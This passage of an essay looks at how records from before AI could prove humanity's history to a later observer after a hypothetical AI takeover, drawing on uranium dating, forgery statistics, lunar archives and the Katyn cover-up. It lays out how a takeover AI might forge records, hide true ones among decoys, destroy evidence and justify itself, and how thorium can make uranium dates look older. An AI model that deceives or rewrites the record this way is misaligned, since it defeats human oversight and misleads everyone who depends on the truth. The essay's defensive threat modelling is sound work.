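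Heller's test gives some idea of how a tutor could influence readers. Few early answers were right, but most were correct after someone posted a spoiler on Reddit on 7 May. The spoiler was true, and readers could check it against the digits. Heller had also asked six questions, so readers knew to look for a body height, a lifespan and so on, and he alone decided which answers were correct. He notes that a real message might have several equally plausible readings. A reviser acting as tutor would supply the hints, ask the questions and mark the answers.

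Parallel texts can let some readers learn a language without a tutor. Scholars learned to read Egyptian hieroglyphs from the Rosetta Stone because it carries the same decree in Greek, which they already knew. Surviving humans who spoke a descendant of one language on a Rosetta Disk could learn the others in the same way. A civilisation that knew none of them could only match the texts to one another until it used pictures or numbers to work out what some of the words meant.

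An observer who learns the language from a reviser can also test that teaching by translating a document the reviser has never seen. If the dictionary is accurate, columns of figures will still add up and captions will still fit their pictures. A dictionary designed to distort known texts will probably produce a mismatch somewhere. Unlisted discs and early signals would be ideal test documents.

### How old is the object?

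Suppose the observer can read the record, and the reviser claims that a rival forged it in 2077. The Golden Record's cover carries a clock that might settle such a dispute, a patch of uranium-238 two centimetres wide. NASA gives the half-life of uranium-238 as 4.468 billion years, so

share that decays in a century = ln 2 × 100 ÷ 4.468 billion ≈ 16 billionths

The observer would need to know the original amount of uranium to better than one part in 60 million to tell 1977 from 2077 by what remains, but NASA's published figure for the patch, 0.00026 microcuries, has only two significant digits.

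NASA suggests measuring the products of decay as well. The patch contains about 2 × 10^18 atoms, less than a milligram, and some 30 billion of them decay in a century. Laboratories can measure amounts that small, but they can't easily tell new atoms from ones that were there at the start. The first product, thorium-234, stops accumulating within months because it soon turns into uranium-234. Uranium-234 does accumulate, but chemical purification can't separate it from other uranium, and ordinary uranium already contains about 3,500 times as much of it as a century of decay would add. The patch is "ultra-pure", but its makers would have had to remove nearly every atom of uranium-234 for the new ones to stand out.

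Stanley (2012), in *A beginner's guide to uranium chronometry in nuclear forensics and safeguards*, recommends a different pair, uranium-234 and the thorium-230 it decays into. A chemist can remove thorium because it is a different element, so this clock starts close to zero. *IRMM-1000a and IRMM-1000b uranium reference materials certified for the production date* gives the equation:

R = λU ÷ (λTh − λU) × (e^(−λU *t*) − e^(−λTh *t*)) + R0 × e^(−λTh *t*)

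- R is the number of thorium-230 atoms now for each atom of uranium-234 at the start.
- *t* is the number of years since someone last purified the uranium.
- λU and λTh are the shares of each isotope that decay in a year, 2.8 and 9.2 millionths.
- R0 is the value of R at the start, from thorium that the purification missed.

For about the first thousand years, this is very nearly λU *t* + R0. After a century, R has risen by about 280 millionths, which is easy to measure. So a speck of ordinary refined uranium would have made a better short-term clock than the purer patch on the Golden Record.

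The method works on real objects. Some uranium cubes from Germany's wartime reactor experiments resurfaced about twenty years after the war. Mayer, Wallenius and colleagues (2015), in *Uranium from German Nuclear Power Projects of the 1940s*, dated one cube to September 1943, give or take six months, and a uranium plate to August 1940, give or take four months. Trace elements pointed to ore from Joachimsthal, in today's Czech Republic. The team concluded that the objects were authentic.

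But R0 can make uranium look older than it is. Uranium from one Canadian mill was 38 years old but appeared to be about 3,370, because the mill had left thorium in it. Stanley cites a check of seven reference materials in which only one gave the right age and the other six seemed too old. A forger in 2077 could use this error to pass off new uranium as old. By the equation above, adding 15 billionths of a gram of thorium-230 to a gram of fresh uranium would make it look a century older.

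Investigators guard against this by reading a second clock, usually protactinium-231 and uranium-235, which Stanley calls "spoof detection". Kayzar and Williams read four such clocks in a single uranium standard, and a smuggler would find it hard to fake all four consistently. A reviser that controlled every nuclear laboratory on Earth probably could, but it wouldn't need to, because it would also have plenty of genuine uranium from the 1970s. The clocks date the uranium patch on the Golden Record's cover, but nothing connects that patch to the disc's contents, so the reviser could even keep the cover and put another disc inside.

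Dating also becomes less precise as a record ages. The half-life of uranium-234 is uncertain by 0.2%, which amounts to an error of roughly a century after 50,000 years. A future observer might well know the half-life more precisely, but this method stops distinguishing ages after some hundreds of thousands of years. Methods based on slower decay can show that a record is 100 million years old, but not whether it was made before or after the takeover.

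Cosmic rays offer another way to date an archive on the Moon. They break up atoms near the surface, producing rare isotopes that accumulate over time, so geologists can estimate how long a rock has been exposed. The same method would show how long an archive had been on the surface, but not when someone engraved it. A forger would need a particle accelerator to imitate these isotopes in fresh metal, and would find it difficult to get the right mix at every depth. However, the isotopes form slowly, so a century makes little difference, and a disc buried under a metre or two of soil, where it is safest, receives little radiation. A forger could also engrave a false text on old metal already on the Moon, such as a leg of an Apollo lander.

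The Golden Record's cover also has a map of 14 pulsars, stars whose regular pulses gradually slow down. A finder could calculate the map's age by comparing its pulse periods with current ones. However, a forger could make a new map look old by copying the periods from an old star catalogue.

### Why agreement has a ceiling

If no single object can prove its own age, the observer might rely on many objects that agree. Suppose it has *n* records that all put Earth's population at about eight billion. If the figure is right, assume that all of them would give it. If it is wrong, they could still agree, either because one forger made them all, with probability *f*, or because each went wrong independently and arrived at the same false figure, with probability *r* each. So

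chance of agreement if the figure is wrong = *f* + (1 − *f*) *r*^*n*

The weight of the evidence is the number by which it multiplies the odds that the figure is right. It equals the chance of agreement if the figure is right, which is 1, divided by the chance if it is wrong:

weight = 1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) *r*^*n*)

With *r* = 0.1, the weights are as follows.

| Agreeing records | No forger (*f* = 0) | *f* = 0.01 | *f* = 0.2 |
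|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 91 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 100 | 5.0 |
| Any number | No limit | 100 | 5 |

As *n* grows, *r*^*n* approaches zero and the weight approaches 1/*f*, so adding records can never raise the weight above 1/*f*. An observer who starts with even odds would be 99% sure at a weight of 91, but only 83% sure at a weight of 5.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes used this reasoning to explain why sensible people reject telepathy even after experiments whose results would almost never happen by chance. Such results rule out luck but not cheating, which most people already thought more likely than telepathy. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann worked out how much weight to give agreement among witnesses of uncertain reliability. Erik Olsson, also a philosopher, argued that agreement counts for nothing unless the witnesses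 are at least partly independent and each has some credibility alone.

Agreement can even count against a claim. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) modelled police line-ups in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In the model, 1% of line-ups are biased, for example because the suspect is the only tall man, and witnesses then choose him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can make the court 95% sure. Witnesses at a fair line-up miss the culprit so often that a long run of identical answers suggests the line-up was biased. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The paper also notes that ancient Jewish courts acquitted a defendant if every judge found him guilty.

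Honest records sometimes disagree. The United Nations estimated that the world's population reached eight billion in November 2022, while the US Census Bureau estimated September 2023. Archivists should leave such discrepancies uncorrected, because an archive without any would look like the work of one author. Discrepancies don't prove that a record is genuine, however, since a careful forger would add some.

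### Channels the reviser couldn't write to

With *f* at 0.2, going from three records to a thousand adds almost nothing to the weight. Keeping three records but cutting *f* to 0.01 multiplies the weight by 18. Another copy in the same vault helps protect against loss, but a record in a channel the reviser couldn't write to would do far more to persuade an observer.

A signal that listeners recorded with their own telescope before the takeover is the best evidence, because only someone who already controlled the transmitter could have forged it. A Golden Record still aboard its probe is fairly good evidence, since a forger would have had to match the probe's speed to swap the disc. A disc dug up on the Moon is weaker, because the reviser may have planted it. Documents from the reviser's own libraries give almost no support to its story. If there is a 90% chance that observers would find the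 same documents even if the story were false, a million of them in perfect agreement raise the odds that it is true by a factor of only 1.1.

Ceilings also multiply across different channels. If a vault and a signal each have a 20% chance of being forged, and no forger could reach both, each has a ceiling of 5 and together they have a ceiling of 25. A third such channel would raise the combined ceiling to 125.

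The value of *f* depends on a record's contents as well as its location. If a disc on the Moon supports the reviser's account, the reviser may well have forged it. The reviser probably didn't forge a disc that contradicts its account, because it has no obvious reason to manufacture evidence against itself. The observer would still have to consider whether such a disc was forged by a rival AI that wanted to discredit the reviser, or by humans who wanted to look better than they were.

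Present AI systems often fail to apply this arithmetic correctly. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested groups of AI agents that read the same feed. The groups accepted a false rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or left the decision to a judge with access to the original material. The agents had treated agreement based on shared evidence as independent confirmation. The paper suggests that each agent should report which fragments of evidence support its conclusion and which connections it added itself. A future observer with centuries to examine the record should be more careful, but a reviser would try to exploit the same mistake.

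### Ten thousand decoys

The reviser might leave the true record alone and surround it with forgeries. The number needed to make a reader give up depends mostly on how long each one takes to check. If every record took twelve hours to decode, as Reddick's message did, finding the true one among 10,000 forgeries would take 60,000 hours on average, or about 30 working years. A computer that only had to compare fingerprints with a trusted anchor would finish in seconds.

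Human institutions give up much sooner. A photography curator at the Library of Congress told Starling Lab that at least one photojournalist offers the library an archive every week, but it can acquire only one every five years. The library therefore turns away about 260 genuine offers for each one it accepts. Heller answered his own mail, and within two weeks he stopped giving hints and replied only to correct or very creative solutions.

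Suppose there is no trusted anchor, and the reader has a test that every true record passes and that a forgery passes with probability *e*. Then among *N* forgeries and one true record,

chance that a record which passes is the true one ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + *eN*)

If one genuine record is mixed with 10,000 decoys, a test that passes the genuine record and 1% of the decoys will let through about 100 forgeries. A record that passes then has about a 1% chance of being genuine. A second independent test of the same quality raises that chance to about 50%, and a third raises it to 99%. The tests could be physical dating, a check that the record's figures agree with each other, and a comparison with outside evidence, such as the foundations of the cities it describes. They have to be independent, because a forger who can fake uranium dates will fake them on every decoy.

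If the decoys contradict one another, true records from different places will stand out because they agree. If the decoys all agree, the observer should suspect one author and count them as a single source.

### Linking a record to its surroundings

Another way to help people tell a true record from a forgery is to tie it firmly to other things. Dated papers happened to help investigators in this way at Katyn, where they were found in the graves of Polish prisoners buried by the Soviet secret police in 1940. Starling Lab, a research group at Stanford and the University of Southern California, deliberately creates such ties.

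Its test case is "Soldier Screaming", a photograph Christopher Morris took during the American invasion of Panama in 1989. A fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered the image, but it couldn't stop a liar from claiming the picture came from a different war. The lab therefore linked the photograph to the contact sheet with the frames before and after it, to Morris's recorded account of the day, and to his press credentials. The wider collection includes 131 slides, passport stamps and pages from *Time*. Each link is a short statement, such as that one file is a contact sheet of another. Someone signs the statement, and the system adds it to a database in which nobody can overwrite earlier entries. Viewing software then shows whether a file has changed, who signed it and when the lab secured it.

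The links help prevent reinterpretation, which fingerprints alone do little to stop. To claim that the photograph came from another war, a liar would also have to explain away the stamps, the magazine and the neighbouring frames. A pre-AI record could link a town's census to its school registers, street maps and photographs in the same way.

The Panama archive shows the method's limits. One sample entry dates a slide to December 1989, but its timestamp is from November 2024, so a reader has to rely on Morris and the slides for the 35 years in between. Morris has nearly 700,000 images, and the lab says it still has to find a way to automate the work without losing human oversight. A reviser could also generate a false photograph along with its contact sheet, its press pass and a convincing recording of the photographer. Links between files in the same archive would do little to expose the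 forgery, because one forger could have made them all. Links between records would be much harder to fake if the census were on the Moon, the school registers were under a forest and the fingerprint of both had already been transmitted in a signal.

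## What would the record leave out?

A pre-AI record contains nothing about what happened after its makers closed it, however well they date and link it. A homeowner who photographs every room before giving the keys to a lodger can later prove that there was a piano, but not whether the lodger sold it, a fire destroyed it or a cousin collected it. In the takeover scenario, several billion people are missing. The record can show that they existed, but the reviser can offer any explanation for their disappearance that starts after the record ends.

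A closed record can still establish a good deal, as these examples show.

| What the record can establish | A lie it would contradict | A lie it would not contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Humans existed | The AI arose on an empty planet | Humans chose to leave for another star |
| How many there were | There were never more than a few million | A plague killed nearly all of them soon after the record closed |
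| How they lived | They had no medicine and starved most winters, so captivity was a rescue | They asked to move into the enclosures |
| Who built the AI, and for what stated purpose | The AI made itself, and owed humans nothing | Its makers later ordered it to take control |
| What they feared | Nobody ever objected to building it | People stopped worrying once they had lived with it |
| What they promised | Humans never offered AI systems anything | Humans broke their promises first |

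The last three rows depend on documents from the people who built AI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI stated that its purpose was to make sure highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up each model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A record with these documents would show what people said, but not whether they meant it or kept their word.

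Most of the lies in the right-hand column are about events after the record closed, so a later closing date leaves less time for them to cover. If the record closes in 2026 and the AI takes over in 2035, the reviser can place an invented plague anywhere in those nine years. If people close a new edition every January, the reviser has at most twelve months, and a plague that killed eight billion people that fast should have left mass graves that an observer could look for. An archive that takes in new data every day would reduce the gap to a day.

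### A flight recorder for the Earth

*A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb, 2022) proposes a live archive on the Moon, which would arrive with a large library and keep receiving new material by laser from Earth. Settlers at a lunar base would use it to rebuild after a disaster, and the paper lists weapons of mass destruction, artificial pandemics, supervolcanoes and asteroids. It compares the archive to an aircraft's black box. *The moon is the perfect spot for humanity's offsite backup* (Tognetti, 2022) quotes Lazarian's explanation that a flight recorder can't save the people on the plane but can save people on other planes. In the takeover scenario, the people on other planes would correspond to whoever the AI meets later.

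Their estimates of the data are as follows, in petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

| Material | Stored at the start | New each year |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.06 | 0.007 |
| Journal articles | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| Films | 1.1 | 0.03 |
| Genetic data on known species | 8.7 | No figure |
| Satellite images | 0.75 | 9 |

Ezell and colleagues assume a laser link of 622 megabits a second, which would carry about 2.5 petabytes a year. The NASA test they cite reached that speed only from the Moon to the Earth. From the Earth to the Moon, it reached 20 megabits a second, or about 0.08 petabytes a year. That would still be enough for all the new books, articles and films, which come to about 0.04 petabytes a year. The satellite images would need a link of about 2,300 megabits a second.

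The design limits the volume of images by keeping only the latest month of them, which is sensible for settlers who want to know the present state of the Earth. It would be a serious mistake in the takeover scenario, because after a month the archive would contain only images that the reviser had sent. Keeping one month of images from each year would add only 0.75 petabytes a year and would preserve a view of every city while people still lived in it.

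The chosen material would also document a slow disaster better than a sudden one. A takeover that lasted a week would end before anyone could write a book about it. News reports would be more useful in that case, but they are not on the list.

The designers of Earth's Black Box, a steel structure planned for an airfield near Queenstown in western Tasmania, had the same comparison in mind. It would be 16 metres long and 4 metres high, according to The Guardian's *Long After the climate apocalypse* (2026), and would record climate measurements, political speeches and reports. Rouser Lab, an environmental communications agency, announced the project in 2021 and planned to finish it in 2022. Hard drives began recording at the 2021 climate talks in Glasgow, and the makers meant to transfer the data to the box later. The University of Tasmania has since dropped out, and a charity now runs the project.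 *An impenetrable steel ‘Black Box’ will record ‘every step’ humanity takes* (Paddison, July 2026) reported that construction had not begun, though the makers were assembling parts and hoped to have the box running by December.

Rob Beamish, who founded the agency, calls the box "essentially indestructible". Its three-inch-thick steel might well protect it from a bushfire, but would not protect it from an AI that controlled Tasmania.

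### When the feed stops or changes

After a takeover, whoever wanted to rewrite history could reach the archive before any investigators did. This reviser would control the laser, the satellites and the newsrooms, and therefore every later entry. Earlier entries are safer if the archive can add data but never overwrite any, and if each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before. But Ezell and colleagues expect human or robotic operators to upgrade the machine from time to time, and the reviser could send its own robots.

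A live archive stops being a reliable record when an AI takes over, but nobody marks the date. An observer has to work out where the true entries end and the false ones begin. That point may be earlier than it seems, since an AI could have edited the feed for months before anyone noticed.

A careful reviser would keep the feed running, because a sudden stop would suggest when something had happened. But a feed could also stop for ordinary reasons. The Instagram page of Earth's Black Box has had no new posts since October 2021, and some people wondered whether the project was a publicity stunt. Beamish said the makers needed engineering plans, building approvals and money.

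A silence at Grokipedia shows how much work it can take to rule out such causes. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched in October 2025. A language model writes the articles and decides on changes that readers suggest, and a public log shows each decision. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, noticed that suggestions had been waiting for weeks, and tested several explanations:

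- The model might be avoiding sensitive topics. They suggested an undisputed fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public, and this got no decision either.
- It might be neglecting obscure pages. The most popular pages had stopped changing too.
- Spam might have overwhelmed it. But 97% of the suggestions were factual corrections, and before the stop it had accepted about three-quarters of those.
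- Only the public queue might have frozen while the articles went on changing. They compared older and newer copies of about 480 pages in the Wayback Machine, and none had changed since 24 April.

DiResta and Robertson could examine a working website and more than 225,000 suggestions, which is probably much more than a future observer would have, but they still didn't know why the updates had stopped. The updates resumed in September, five months after stopping.

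They also found that the log's record of earlier decisions had changed. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, had copied the log in Grokipedia's first months. Its copy showed that the encyclopedia had approved ten changes to the article on the actress Prunella Scales. The live log now listed nine of the ten as rejected, although the article seemed to include them. The likely cause was a mass rewrite on 14 March, which broke the links between suggestions and the passages they referred to. The outside copy proved that the log had changed, but the change was probably a software fault rather than a deception. Someone who finds a similar mismatch between a lunar archive and a later record should be just as slow to assume that the change was deliberate.

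It would be harder to get false information into the archive if it made its own observations. A telescope on the Moon with a 10-centimetre lens could make out details on Earth about 2.6 km across, enough to show cities going dark. Someone rewriting history could leave the lights on in empty streets, or fly to the Moon and change the telescope's recordings, but both would take planning.

Tree rings, ice cores and corals also record the climate, and they don't depend on a feed. Katharine Hayhoe, an atmospheric scientist at Texas Tech University, told Paddison that Earth's Black Box could help validate the climate history in these natural records. They should also serve as a check on the box. If a feed describes another century of busy factories and traffic, the air trapped in that century's ice should contain their exhaust.

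### What a missing record would prove

The observer might find an empty shelf in the vault. An English court dealt with a similar problem in *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith's shop, where the apprentice removed the stones while pretending to weigh it. When the boy asked for the jewel back, he got only the empty socket. Nobody could value the missing stones, so the Chief Justice told the jury to presume the strongest case against the goldsmith and award the boy the price of the finest stones that would fit, unless the goldsmith produced the originals.

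American courts can let a jury infer that deleted electronic messages would have hurt the side that failed to keep them. After Epic Games sued Google over its app store, Google continued to let many employees' chats delete automatically after 24 hours. In 2023 the judge told the jury it could make this inference about the lost chats, and the jury found for Epic. Since 2015, federal rules have allowed this instruction for lost electronic data only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information.

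An observer could draw conclusions about a reviser from a missing record, but only if it knew that the record had existed. It might know this from a list of launches, a mention in another document, or an anchor that matches no surviving file. Unlisted discs are the hardest for a reviser to find. Their drawback is that a reviser who does find one can destroy it without leaving evidence that it existed.

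The observer also has to compare deliberate destruction with accident, war and decay:

weight = chance of the loss if the reviser is hiding something ÷ chance of the loss if it isn't

Nearly every hard drive fails within a few centuries, so a missing one is almost no evidence that someone rewrote history. Suppose a reviser would certainly destroy a particular ceramic plate, while accidents destroy one such plate in five over the same period. The plate's absence is then five times as likely if there was a reviser as if there wasn't. One war could destroy ten plates at once, so the ratios for ten missing plates can't simply be multiplied to get 5^10. If the chance of such a war is 5%, the ratio for all ten is at most 20.

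The pattern of losses may be more informative than the number. Suppose five of the ten plates carry population tables and five carry music, and only the music survives. A war would destroy plates without regard to subject, and if it destroyed five at random, the chance of losing exactly the five with population tables would be 1 in 252. The reviser could hide this pattern by destroying the music as well.

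Even strong evidence that the AI destroyed the records wouldn't tell the observer what had happened to the humans. In Armory v Delamirie, where a goldsmith's shop kept the stones from a jewel, the jury could estimate their value because the empty socket showed their size. Missing records leave no similar limit on what they might have contained. Pre-AI records also end before the AI began to act, so their destruction mainly suggests that the AI's account of what humans were like is false. The AI may also have destroyed them for another reason, such as to use the metal.

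### Flattering and frank records

A record can survive intact and still mislead because of what its makers chose to include. The committee that designed the Golden Record deliberately left out war, poverty, disease and crime. The disc includes a greeting from Kurt Waldheim, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, who says that humans are "seeking only peace and friendship". In 1986 journalists revealed that he had concealed much of his service with the German army in the Balkans during the Second World War. A reviser could discredit the disc without forging anything, by showing the observer genuine photographs of Hiroshima and asking what else the humans had left out.

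Ezell and colleagues criticise the Golden Record for selection bias, because a few people decided how to represent everyone. They want their archive to include conflicts and the neglect of catastrophic risks, so that survivors can avoid the same mistakes. A larger archive would not remove selection bias by itself, because existing databases are biased too. They would therefore collect unwritten knowledge, especially from underrepresented groups, and involve social scientists in choosing the material.

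In the takeover scenario, admitting to famines and massacres would also give an observer more reason to believe the record, because people usually lie in their own favour. The observer may then trust its population tables too. But the reviser could quote the admissions in its own defence. The Second World War killed some 70 million people, and humans slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year. The observer wants to know how the AI treats anyone weaker than itself, and the reviser could cite such figures to argue that humans had little right to complain.

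Human cruelty to chickens would give the AI a good debating point but a poor defence, because it is no evidence that the AI is kind. If the AI learned its behaviour from humans, the observer might be more worried. The point could still sway the observer's sympathies, and an observer who thinks humans deserved their fate may not care how the AI brought it about.

Leaving the slaughter of animals out of the record wouldn't hide it, because the reviser would still have the slaughterhouse accounts, and bones in landfills would support them. The record's makers can only decide whether the observer learns about it from humans or from the reviser, and learning about it from humans seems clearly better. A frank record should also include the campaigns against cruelty and the laws that resulted, since they happened too.

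### Where "before AI" ends

Even honest people now use AI to write some of their text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied 5.1 million web pages from copies of the web made monthly or less often between January 2019 and August 2026. After correcting for AI detectors' errors, they estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

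The figure was 11.6% for the sites with the best connections to the rest of the web, such as those of large institutions, and 27.5% for the most obscure. That is unfortunate because the obscure sites show ordinary life, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Government and university sites had less AI text than commercial ones. Wikipedia, which several lunar archives include, also contains some. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate, based on a single detector, that AI may have generated over 5% of newly created English articles.

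An observer couldn't reliably identify human-written pages by style, and dates are a better guide. Visokay and colleagues' corrected estimates of the share of AI text in 2019 range from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how well connected the sites were. Much of this is probably error, because hardly anyone was publishing AI text then.

Some people already keep older data separate for this reason. The programmer John Graham-Cumming maintains a list of such collections, which he calls Low-background Steel after the steel made before the first nuclear tests. Instrument makers prized that steel because it was free of fallout. The list includes a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022 and software that GitHub collected in February 2020 and stored in the Svalbard mine. Robyn Speer ran a database of how often people use each word, with data up to 2021, but stopped updating it in 2024 because AI text had spoiled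 the sources.

The age of such a collection still needs proof, and a timestamp from 2026 can't show that someone saved a page in 2015. The OpenTimestamps project stamped a large part of the Internet Archive in 2017, which shows that those files are older than modern chatbots.

A cutoff at the end of 2022 may be too strict. If a dog walker asks a chatbot to tidy her website, the chatbot may add errors and make her sound like everyone else, but that is different from deliberately falsifying history. The important date is when an AI first became able to slant the record for its own purposes, and nobody knows when that was or will be.

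Stopping in 2022 would also exclude much of the most relevant evidence. The statement on extinction came out in 2023, and Anthropic made its promise about its models in 2025. A sensible compromise is to keep the material in dated layers, each with its own anchor. An observer could then use the layer from before 2022 to check the later ones. If the population tables for 2026 don't follow plausibly from those for 2021, one of them is wrong.

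Grokipedia, an AI-written account of humanity, may eventually go into space as well. When it went online, Musk wrote that he wanted copies "etched in a stable oxide in orbit, the Moon and Mars", according to TechRepublic's *Elon Musk Takes On Wikipedia With AI-Powered Grokipedia Launch*. In January 2026 he was promoting it as a way for people to preserve their life stories, and *Elon Musk affirme que « l'immortalité peut être à votre portée »* still described sending it into space as a future possibility. No outlet appears to have reported a space launch since.

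An observer who found such an AI-written copy on Mars might wrongly assume from its remote location that it was independent of AI. The copy could still be useful if its label gave the author and date. It would show what one AI wrote about humans before any AI had a takeover to explain, and a reviser that later told a different story would have to explain the change. Storing the 2022 copy of Wikipedia beside it would let the observer see where the two already disagreed.

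## What have copies beyond a ruler's reach done to official history?

Governments have often tried to rewrite a country's history. No AI has tried to rewrite the whole world's, so these attempts are the nearest evidence of what an outside record can do against a reviser. An "outside record" here means anything the ruler did not control, even if nobody made it as a record.

| What the ruler wanted gone | Where the outside evidence was | Did the ruler know of it? | What dated it | How long the lie or gap lasted | What it changed |
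|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Katyn massacre, 1940 | Graves, letters, witnesses, photographs abroad | Most of it, from 1943 | Diaries and letters that stop in spring 1940 | 47 years | Convinced an American inquiry in 1952; Soviet history only in 1990 |
| The murder of Warsaw's Jews | Boxes and milk cans under the ghetto | Apparently not | Dated diaries and posters | The regime fell in 1945 | Preserved the victims' own account |
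| Beria's career, 1953 | Encyclopedias already sold | Yes | Publication in 1950 | Failed abroad at once | Made the erasure famous |
| Akhenaten's reign | An abandoned city, reused building blocks | Partly | Years of his reign, letters from foreign kings | About 3,100 years | Put him back among the kings |
| Maya books, 1562 | Four surviving books | Probably not | Style and radiocarbon | Still lost | Little, since none of the four is a history |

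### The graves at Katyn

The Soviet Union occupied eastern Poland in September 1939 and sent thousands of Polish officers, policemen and officials to camps at Kozelsk, Starobelsk and Ostashkov. In March 1940 Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police (the NKVD), proposed shooting them, along with Poles in prisons further west. Stalin and the rest of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, agreed. A later KGB count put the dead at 21,857, 4,421 of them in the Katyn Forest near Smolensk (European Court of Human Rights, *Janowiec and Others v. Russia*, 2013).

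The German army took Smolensk in 1941, and on 13 April 1943 Berlin radio announced the discovery of the graves at Katyn. One pit, 28 metres long, held some 3,000 bodies in twelve layers. According to Fischer's *Stalin's Killing Field*, an article in the CIA's own journal, the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, hoped the news would split the Soviet Union from its allies. So the truth came first from practised liars with an obvious motive, who inflated the number of dead to 10,000.

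They were right that the Soviets carried out the Katyn massacre. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Katyn Forest Massacre* (1952) sets out the evidence, much of it from the bodies. Major Adam Solski's diary ends on 9 April 1940, when guards drove him into a wood with "some kind of summer resort" and took his watch and wedding ring. The NKVD had a rest house 700 metres from the graves, as even the Soviet Special Commission (1944) stated. Most of the dead wore overcoats or winter underwear, which suits April far better than the summer of 1941, when the Germans captured them according to the Soviet account.

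Other evidence came from outside the forest. Two Polish officers who had read thousands of inquiries from relatives testified that in every one the last news from the prisoner dated from April or May 1940. A survivor of Kozelsk noticed that the published list of bodies followed the groups in which the prisoners had left the camp. The German lieutenant who received visitors at the graves had to ask some Poles why so many of the letters carried a Kozelsk address, which suggests that the Germans had not forged them.

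The bullets were German, which pointed the other way, but their manufacturer told the committee that his firm had exported that type to eastern Europe before the war.

John Van Vliet, an American colonel whom the Germans brought from a prison camp to see the graves, hated his captors and had decided not to believe them. The state of the victims' clothes and boots changed his mind. He knew from his own captivity how fast both wore out, and he saw without being told that these men could not have worn theirs for another year.

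### What the Soviet investigators added

Moscow radio replied within two days that the Germans had captured the prisoners in 1941 and shot them. The Red Army retook Smolensk that September, and security officers then had about three months at the site before a public commission began work. *The Katyn Lie* (Wasilewski, 2020) describes, from Russian archives, how the officers forged papers dated between mid-1940 and mid-1941 and laid them beside the bodies to make it seem that the men had still been alive then. The officers also forced witnesses who had spoken to the Germans to recant.

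The public commission, under the surgeon Nikolai Burdenko, reported in January 1944. It claimed 11,000 bodies, though the Polish Red Cross had found just over 4,000. The House committee counted only nine documents in the commission's evidence with dates after May 1940. The security officers had dated the shootings to late August and September 1941. The final report extended the dates to December, although no witness mentioned anything after September. One witness described a conversation in March 1943 about work that the other speaker supposedly did in April.

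Some of the forged evidence was more convincing. A schoolteacher told the commission that she had hidden an escaped Polish officer in 1941, and showed it a textbook in which she said she had written the name he gave her. The name matched number 3796 on the German list of the dead. Publishing a true record also lets a forger make a false record match it.

Stalin's earlier lies had made the cover-up harder. When Polish leaders asked him in December 1941 where the officers were, he suggested that they had escaped to Manchuria. The following March he hinted that they had scattered when Germany invaded. In all the talks of 1941 and 1942, no Soviet official suggested that the Germans might have captured them. Once the graves were public, the Soviet government needed to claim that it had known all along that the prisoners were near Smolensk, but the Poles had notes of the earlier talks, in which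 it had said otherwise.

### Forty-seven years

At Nuremberg in 1946, Soviet prosecutors charged the Germans with the Katyn massacre. The tribunal heard three witnesses from each side and left Katyn out of its judgment. In 1952 the House committee, after hearing 81 witnesses, unanimously blamed the NKVD. The committee had its own Cold War motives, but later documents confirmed its finding. A reader could have found out by 1952 who had killed the men at Katyn, but the Soviet account remained official for another 38 years.

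During the war, the Allies needed the Red Army. Fischer recounts that a general in Washington suppressed Van Vliet's 1945 report and later explained that the army still had Japan to defeat. Roosevelt's envoy George Earle had also concluded that the Soviets were guilty. Roosevelt rejected the conclusion and forbade him in writing to publish it, and Earle spent the rest of the war in Samoa.

In Poland, censors removed every mention of the Katyn massacre. The trade union Solidarity put up a memorial in 1981 that read only "Katyn, 1940", and the police confiscated it. The date was enough to implicate the Soviets, because the Germans had not yet reached Smolensk in 1940. Moscow also monitored what foreigners said about the massacre. A Soviet memo published by the History and Public Policy Program, probably written in 1976, describes Western "provocations" over Katyn.

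The best records of the Katyn massacre were in Moscow. In 1959 the head of the KGB, Aleksandr Shelepin, proposed destroying the victims' files because an accident might reveal the operation, but he thought the minutes of the panel that sentenced them could be kept. Beria's proposal to shoot the prisoners and the Politburo's decision to approve it went into a packet that only the Party leader could open.

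Another record lay unnoticed in the United States, which held photographs that German aircraft had taken of the area between 1941 and 1944. In 1981 the CIA analyst Robert Poirier used them to show that the ground over the graves had changed before the Germans arrived, and that the NKVD had later bulldozed some of them. The German crews were looking for military targets, so they had no reason to fake pictures of a clearing. The public first heard of this evidence in 1991, when it helped investigators find more graves near Kharkov.

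By then the Soviet leadership had confessed. Polish historians had been demanding the files, demonstrators had marched in Warsaw in 1988, and in 1989 three officials warned Mikhail Gorbachev that waiting would make their position worse. On 13 April 1990, exactly 47 years after the Berlin broadcast, he gave Poland's president a set of documents, and the Soviet news agency blamed Beria and his subordinates. The documents did not include the Politburo's order. Boris Yeltsin released it in 1992 and used the occasion to attack his rival Gorbachev.

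The outside evidence had made the accusation too specific for a vague apology to answer. But it took a political change in Moscow to produce the admission, and the denials continued even after that. The Hoover Institution described the truth as still "hotly denied" 65 years after the graves became public.

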